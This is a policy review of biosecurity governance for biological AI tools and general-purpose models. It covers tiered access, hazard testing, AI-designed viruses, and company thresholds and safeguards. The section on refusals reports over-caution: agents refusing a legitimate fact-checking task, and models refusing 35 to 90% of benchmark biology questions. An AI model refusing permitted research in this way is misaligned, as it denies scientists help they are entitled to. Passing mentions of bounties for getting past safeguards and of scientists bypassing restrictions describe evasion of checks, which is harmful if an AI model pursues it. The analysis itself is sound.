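Controlling data has an advantage over managed access because laboratory data are expensive to produce, whereas anyone with the right skills can write a model's code. If the most sensitive data stayed secure, developers might have less reason to restrict access to their models, and Bloomfield and colleagues hope that data controls would make open release easier to defend.

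The proposal assumes that a model needs a particular type of data to gain a related ability, which Bloomfield and colleagues admit is partly a hypothesis. If models can learn the same things from large amounts of less sensitive data, the levels will need to be redrawn. The levels also leave out chemistry, so they would not cover the data on poisons that Campbell and colleagues want to restrict. The Global Risk Index and NTI's framework both include small-molecule tools, so they would cover a generator like the one in the 2022 experiment.

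### Measuring a hazard without creating it

Sorting tools by danger requires judging what each one can do. Companies test chatbots by trying to make them do something dangerous, but Halstead explains why this works badly for biological tools. Chatbot testers are mostly checking whether the chatbot will give a novice information that experts already have, whereas testing a design tool this way may produce something that no expert knew, such as a design for a new pathogen. Somebody would have to make the pathogen to find out whether the design worked, and the same was true of the poisons predicted in the 2022 experiment.

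Many developers of biological tools have said that testers should take care not to create "roadmaps for misuse". There are several ways to learn something about a tool's dangers without creating one.

Halstead would start with a review of the scientific literature. Officials would list the abilities that worried them and search published papers for evidence that existing tools had them. This is cheap, and it is fairly safe because it produces no new dangerous information. Halstead would still keep the results private, since collecting scattered findings can draw attention to them. But a review can only cover what developers decided to publish, and the tool is often public by the time the paper appears. A review therefore suits a government tracking the field better than a developer deciding whether to release a model.

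A developer could instead use a proxy test, in which the model attempts a harmless task that requires similar skills to a harmful one. Rivera wants funding for such tests and for studies that compare what people can design with and without a tool. Developers already measure how accurately their models predict the results of experiments, but an accuracy score is difficult to convert into a level of danger. A standard test will also be difficult to write because the tools' inputs and outputs vary so much. The more harmless the task, the more the tester has to assume about how the result applies to harmful ones.

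The remaining option is to ask experts, as GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does. The paper estimates how many people epidemics started by lone attackers might kill each year. Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with very good records of predicting events, then gave their own estimates as ranges. The paper presents this as a way to turn capability test results into an estimate of risk, and says that the underlying evidence needs to improve. Eleven people is a small group, and there are few if any past cases to check their estimates against.

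NTI (2026) has brought together organisations that test AI models for biological capabilities in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, because many of them have had little technical contact with one another. NTI says that a test may examine a model, a complete system, a set of safeguards or the effect of AI on what people can do, but that none of these "directly measure biological risk".

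A rough answer may be enough for assigning tiers, though. A developer choosing between level 1 and level 3 for a tool doesn't need an estimate of annual deaths, and for most tools a description of what they do will make the level fairly clear. The few tools near the top are harder to place. It would make sense to identify them with a literature review and proxy tests, then ask a small group of experts with proper security to decide whether anyone should test them further.

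Even a good test can go out of date quickly. Scientific American asked Allison Berke, who co-wrote the data proposal, how soon the first signs of an ability to design viruses would turn into full ability. "We don't have a great sense of how that capability curve is progressing," she said.

### Do the tools help attackers much?

These proposals would be of little use if biological AI tools made little difference to an attacker. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in December 2024 and concluded that the tools available then posed no immediate risk. The 13 authors include academics, policy researchers and staff of two AI companies, Cohere and Mistral.

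Their first argument is that the tools were not very good. Studies had found, for instance, that structures predicted by AlphaFold were less useful for designing drugs than structures measured in a laboratory. They expected progress to be slower and less predictable than in other areas of AI because biological data are expensive and often private. Like critics of the 2022 experiment, they argue that an attacker needs materials and practical skills as well as a design. Even scientists in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme found it hard to give a germ the properties they wanted. Peppin and colleagues knew of no one who had used a biological AI tool to cause real harm.

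They don't dismiss the danger of biological harm from AI, which they call a future risk. They want researchers to study the whole chain from idea to attack, and to pay more attention to models built for biology than to general-purpose ones. The second recommendation fits quite well with the proposals for tiers.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the case for worrying more in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Qureshi and colleagues, in their analysis of ESM3, cite the paper for the claim that AI is highly likely to give attackers significant help. But Brent and McKelvey mainly examine whether general models can guide someone through the important steps of making a weapon, so they only partly answer Peppin and colleagues' doubts about specialist tools.

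Halstead disagrees with Peppin and colleagues more directly, partly over which people to worry about. Peppin and colleagues mention an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials for a biological attack, and they find it somewhat reassuring. Halstead also thinks that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI, but treats this as the starting point for concern. On this view, the main danger from biological tools is that they could let an expert do something worse than was possible before, rather than that they would turn a novice into an expert.

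If that is right, the need for laboratory skills is less reassuring than it sounds. Most people lack those skills, which is a good reason not to expect many attacks, but the people who have them are the ones who could use the tools.

The tools are also becoming easier to use. In 2024 Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use them successfully, because using them required both scientific knowledge and programming skills, but expected that general-purpose AI would eventually be able to run the tools for them. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several research groups had built AI agents that could review literature, design experiments and analyse data. Zakaria warns that connecting biological tools to such systems could make misuse easier. Such connections are a problem for any scheme that grades tools one at a time, because a tool's tier may depend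 on what other software can use it.

### New viruses designed with AI

Peppin and colleagues' first argument, that the tools don't work very well, has become outdated faster than their second. In March 2025 the US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which many people in the field treated as the standard assessment. The report concluded that AI tools could design relatively simple things, such as individual proteins, but not a new virus from scratch. It recommended watching for signs of change, including the ability to reliably generate the genome of a working virus.

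In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to compose complete genomes for new viruses. The New York Times (2026) reported that no one had created new kinds of virus this way before. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers said they posed no danger to people (Common Dreams). Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, and the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant, as CIDRAP reports in *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

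The National Academies' conclusion was therefore out of date within 18 months, at least for viruses that infect bacteria. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* cautions that the study does not show that AI can design a virus that could cause a pandemic. The study also required a team of experts with a laboratory, which supports Peppin and colleagues' argument about practical skills.

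The study is in effect a proxy test, though the researchers were trying to develop treatments, not measure a hazard. It showed that an ability exists without anyone making something that could infect a person. Like all such tests, it can't establish how far the ability extends to other viruses, and nobody should do the experiments that would.

In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the result promising, but said that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists while "the governance to safely steer it does not." They want new oversight, which according to Scientific American might include policies from the US National Institutes of Health and the World Health Organization. Hanke had already helped write the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels, so his criticism of the present rules is unsurprising. But the study's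 authors also called for better biosecurity, and they had less reason to draw attention to the dangers of their work.

### What restrictions would cost researchers

Many developers of biological AI tools are academics, and Rivera argues against restricting the tools too soon, mainly because security experts have not agreed on which threats they want developers to prevent. Without that agreement, developers can't tell which tools need protection or which users to turn away. Managed access would then obstruct honest research more than it improved security, and Rivera concludes that it is "not the most appropriate control" for current tools.

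NTI's framework, published four months later, partly addresses this by describing the kinds of misuse that developers should consider. It doesn't address Rivera's other complaint, that there are no reliable methods for testing whether a tool has a dangerous ability. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that best practices for such testing don't exist yet.

Restrictions also make a tool less useful. Scientists often want to adapt a model to their own problem or build it into other software, which usually requires a full copy. They also need to check one another's work. When *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had not seen the code. They warned that other scientists would waste time rebuilding the model, as had already happened with AlphaFold 2.

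A university laboratory that puts a model online for others to use also has to pay for servers, maintain the software and find someone to check the users. Few research grants cover this. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, adds that the scientist who does this work may get no credit for it. Promotion committees have only recently begun to value open software, and the author doubts that they will see a restricted release as an achievement. Many journals and funders also require scientists to share their data and tools openly.

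Poorer laboratories could lose the most. Carter and Butchello found that legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government, and one person Carter and Butchello interviewed said researchers might fear losing their funding or being intimidated if they had to reveal what they were studying. Restrictions on data could also put poorer laboratories at a disadvantage because, as Rivera points out, a rich laboratory can produce its own data.

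But a scientist who can download an open model for free may still lack the computers or programming skills to run it. A well-designed online service would remove the need for both. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning managed access for its own AI system. CEPI regards serving responsible users worldwide as a key challenge and wants to set clear access criteria in advance. It discussed the problem with the World Health Organization's African office at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

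Rivera expects that some future tools will need restrictions. Some protein designers argue that a design is harmless until someone makes it, and would concentrate on DNA screening. Rivera replies that it is better to catch a threat at the design stage than to wait for a physical one. Rivera therefore recommends that the US government pay for secure computers at its national laboratories, where universities could host risky models without bearing the cost. This seems the most useful of Rivera's recommendations, because it would help scientists now and make managed access much more practical if the government later required it.

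None of the proposals can do much about models that are already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 61.5% of the Global Risk Index's most worrying tools, or eight of the 13, are fully open source. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. How much this matters depends on how quickly the tools improve. If next year's models are far more capable, controlling access to them could still prevent a good deal of harm. If existing models are already good enough for an attacker, governments will have to rely on DNA screening and other checks on the physical steps.

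## How AI companies restrict biology and chemistry in general-purpose models

Few specialised biological AI tools have any safeguards, but the companies behind the best-known chatbots already limit what their models will do in biology and chemistry. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, base these limits on what a model could help someone do, regardless of how far the work is from patients. A chemist working on a medicine that may never reach a clinical trial can meet the same refusals as anyone else, unless the company has agreed to an exception. These limits affect molecular design more than they used to, because general-purpose models now do some of the work that once needed specialised tools.

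### General models that design proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence of binding across five targets, meaning that some of the proteins attached to the molecules OpenAI had chosen. Many protein medicines work this way, by attaching to a molecule in the body. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised models still helped with part of the work.

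Anthropic has reported a higher rate for Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its designs bound, depending on the set-up. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. Anthropic considers 10–15% typical for the field today, a range that includes OpenAI's 11%, though rates for different targets are hard to compare. A protein that binds may still be useless or unsafe as a medicine, and neither company's result shows that the models could design a harmful protein.

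General models can also operate specialised tools. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design workflows. Halstead had predicted this in 2024.

OpenAI has a chemistry test of drug-design skills, including predicting how toxic a molecule is. GPT-Rosalind, a version of its general model with extra training for the life sciences, scored 27.5% in mid-2026, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). The general model did almost as well as the specialised one, though both scores were low.

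### Thresholds for known and new weapons

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has three tiers. A model in the lowest tier gives people little more help than a search engine would, or gives experts minor help. The two higher tiers are similar to Anthropic's thresholds.

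| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | The model lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise take one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| OpenAI | The model gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without a person |

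These are hazard-based controls, since a model can cross a threshold even if nobody has misused it. But the hazard depends partly on who gets the help. An answer that a virologist already knows could make a large difference to a student, so the companies have to consider the user as well as the model.

AI companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date stops a company from calling a new model harmless merely because last year's models were nearly as helpful.

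Both companies are mainly concerned with mass harm. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to events at least as bad as Covid-19, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths. The attempts to kill Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny would fall far below either level. The companies still don't allow people to use their models for smaller attacks. Anthropic, for example, covers other harms in a separate usage policy.

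OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical threats but prioritizes biological tests because it thinks biological threats could be more severe. Since a disease can spread from person to person, this reason is easier to defend than the one OpenAI gave in 2024, which Blum disputed. The priority on biology may still mean less testing of the kind of capability that worried people in 2022.

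### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. They include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic also has security measures against theft of the model, and it pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its safeguards.

For models that could help with new weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections of at least this strength to a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying threats and advise governments on how to detect and respond to them. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or steal a model. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own.

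This division dates from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company had previously committed to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. The concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections at the chemical and biological thresholds doesn't depend on what competitors do.

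OpenAI (2026) says its *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while a newer framework explains how it meets legal requirements. The *Preparedness Framework* has High and Critical capability thresholds. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

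OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, but when deciding whether to deploy a model, it also considers how likely harm is with safeguards in place. It can therefore release a very capable model to the public if it thinks the safeguards are good enough. This approach is closer to tracking risk than hazard, and it depends on the safeguards staying with the model. They would be much less useful if someone stole a copy of the model and ran it elsewhere.

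### Access for vetted scientists

The user's purpose starts to matter when the companies make exceptions for people they trust. OpenAI asks who is applying, where they work and whether they are authorised to apply for their organisation. The applicant's biology research must also fit the institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI decides whether to approve the application and can ask for more information at any time.

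OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind in a similar way. It first limited the model to "trusted organizations". The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the users as qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. In September 2026 OpenAI made the model available worldwide to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have strong safety oversight and keep access secure. The drug company Novo Nordisk, for example, is using GPT-Rosalind to help researchers analyse complex datasets and test hypotheses.

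Another programme serves the US government and allied partners with approved public health and biodefence missions. They can use GPT-Rosalind for tasks such as planning outbreak responses and developing diagnostic tests, as OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains. OpenAI still limits some biological and chemical assistance for these users, monitors their use and can revoke access.

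Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. In non-binding plans from October 2024, it described vetting partners by how trustworthy they were overall and how beneficial their use would be (Anthropic, 2026). The hazard determines when someone has to explain their purpose, as it does with DNA orders and the managed access that NTI proposes for specialised tools.

The company makes the final decision about which organisations to approve, and it may have a financial interest in approving them. OpenAI began charging its published prices for GPT-Rosalind in October 2026, so it earns money from the organisations it approves. DNA suppliers have the same conflict of interest. OpenAI also has good reason to be careful, since serious misuse would damage it far more than losing one customer.

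Good scientists may also have trouble qualifying. A researcher who works alone has no organisation for OpenAI to verify, and a small laboratory may not be able to afford the security that GPT-Rosalind's users need. Like the legitimacy checks that Carter and Butchello studied, these criteria will probably favour rich, established institutions.

### The cost of refusals

These restrictions can block the work of people who don't have special access, including those who haven't thought to apply for it. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who works on biosecurity at the University of Virginia, describes giving a group of AI agents the manuscript of a long review of AI and biosecurity research, along with its sources, and asking them to verify every claim. This worked well until the agents reached material on dual-use technology and ways around safeguards. Nearly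 every model Turner tried then refused, and Turner finished the check by rereading the paper.

The refusal in this case led to some tedious proofreading, and the mistake is understandable because the subject was so close to the ones the companies want to block. But people who study biological threats, including those trying to prevent attacks, are among the most likely to run into such refusals.

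When SecureBio compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with other models, two of them, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two sets on pathology and molecular biology. They scored better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. SecureBio uses such tests to look for worrying capabilities, so the figures don't show how often a working biologist meets a refusal. Still, a scientist would find it hard to rely on an assistant that refused a third of their questions.

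According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had bypassed its restrictions, but it did not say that they intended harm.

Neither Turner's experience nor SecureBio's figures show how much research people have delayed or abandoned, so it is hard to say whether the restrictions are too strict. Their mistakes are probably more annoying than those in DNA screening, because a DNA supplier with doubts about an order can ask the customer to explain it. An automatic classifier blocks a question without asking anyone, and the user then has to find another tool or apply for special access.

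### What the evaluations measure

OpenAI describes its routine tests as proxies for the dangers it worries about. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI therefore also uses expert testers and other evidence, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It regards the result of one round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people may later find ways to get more out of it.

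*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new tests. One used 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. In another, the model had to invent methods for prediction problems in biology, which were graded on accuracy and originality. These skills are useful in science, but OpenAI thinks this kind of creativity might also lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

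A third test measured how much of a long laboratory project the model could carry out by itself. The laboratory was simulated, the organisms were harmless, and the model could use advanced facilities that few attackers would have. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying, so it can use the test to compare models but not to tell whether one has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with new biological threats. Working in a secure setting, they gave a version without the usual safeguards short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI published their conclusion but not the details, for the same reason that Urbina and Ekins kept their list of molecules private.

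OpenAI's latest models can design proteins that bind to a chosen target, but they seem to be much worse at coming up with a new danger from a vague request. That weakness makes the protein results less worrying. However, this assessment is only the opinion of two people, and an expert who already had an idea would not need the model to suggest one.

Turner's review is mostly about the large gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. A benchmark can show that a model knows the answer to a laboratory question. Estimating the risk also requires knowing whether the answer helps a real person succeed, how many people would try, and whether a DNA supplier or the police would stop them. A company can study the first by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but it is much less likely to find out the other two.

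This objection to thresholds is weaker than it sounds. A company can't wait for a reliable estimate of the risk before deciding whether to release a model, and a threshold lets it act on what it can measure. But the company shouldn't present a test score as the probability of an attack, and critics shouldn't treat a refusal to release a model as proof that the model could cause an attack.

### Companies judging their own models

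The companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior staff member decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Both companies are competing to release better models, so they have a reason to conclude that a model is safe enough.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, objected that the High threshold for biology and chemistry was vague because it could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI's 2026 framework defines a novice but still doesn't specify how many novices the model must help. The critique expresses fairly little concern about misuse in general, because people would probably notice small incidents before large ones and a company can withdraw a model from its own service. This reasoning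 is more convincing for poisons than for a contagious disease, where the first incident could also be the largest.

A company can also change a threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". Nobody outside the company had to approve the revision, though it may well have been an improvement, and Anthropic publishes a record of its revisions.

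Outside testing helps somewhat because it lets outsiders find mistakes, but the company still decides what to do about them. OpenAI turned off its biological filters so that SecureBio could see what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, which an independent tester could not have done without permission. OpenAI also offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

Anthropic wants to regularly get public reviews of its risk reports. For now, it has to get one only if a report omits important information and covers a model capable enough to automate much of AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. A model that crosses a chemical or biological threshold doesn't automatically need one, even though chemical and biological risks are among the clearest dangers in the policy.

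Some of these policies are no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI uses its 2026 framework to comply with a California law on frontier AI and as its safety document under the EU's Code of Practice. This makes it harder for OpenAI to stop addressing biological and chemical risks, but the company still designed the tiers itself.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no federal law that gives an agency broad authority over AI. One Senate bill, S. 3952, would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and would address the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats. Another, S. 4363, concerns the next national assessment of biological threats, which could examine the risks from engineering biology. Common standards would at least make companies' results comparable.

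Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Its policy suggests that third parties should decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. Outside oversight would deal with the conflict of interest much better than asking companies to be stricter with themselves. An agency would need expert staff and access to unreleased models, and it would still have to work with the same imperfect tests.

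Anthropic's proposal would probably not cover most specialised design tools, because their makers are not frontier developers. If Claude or ChatGPT refused to help a user, that person could still download an open protein-design model and run it without anyone's permission.
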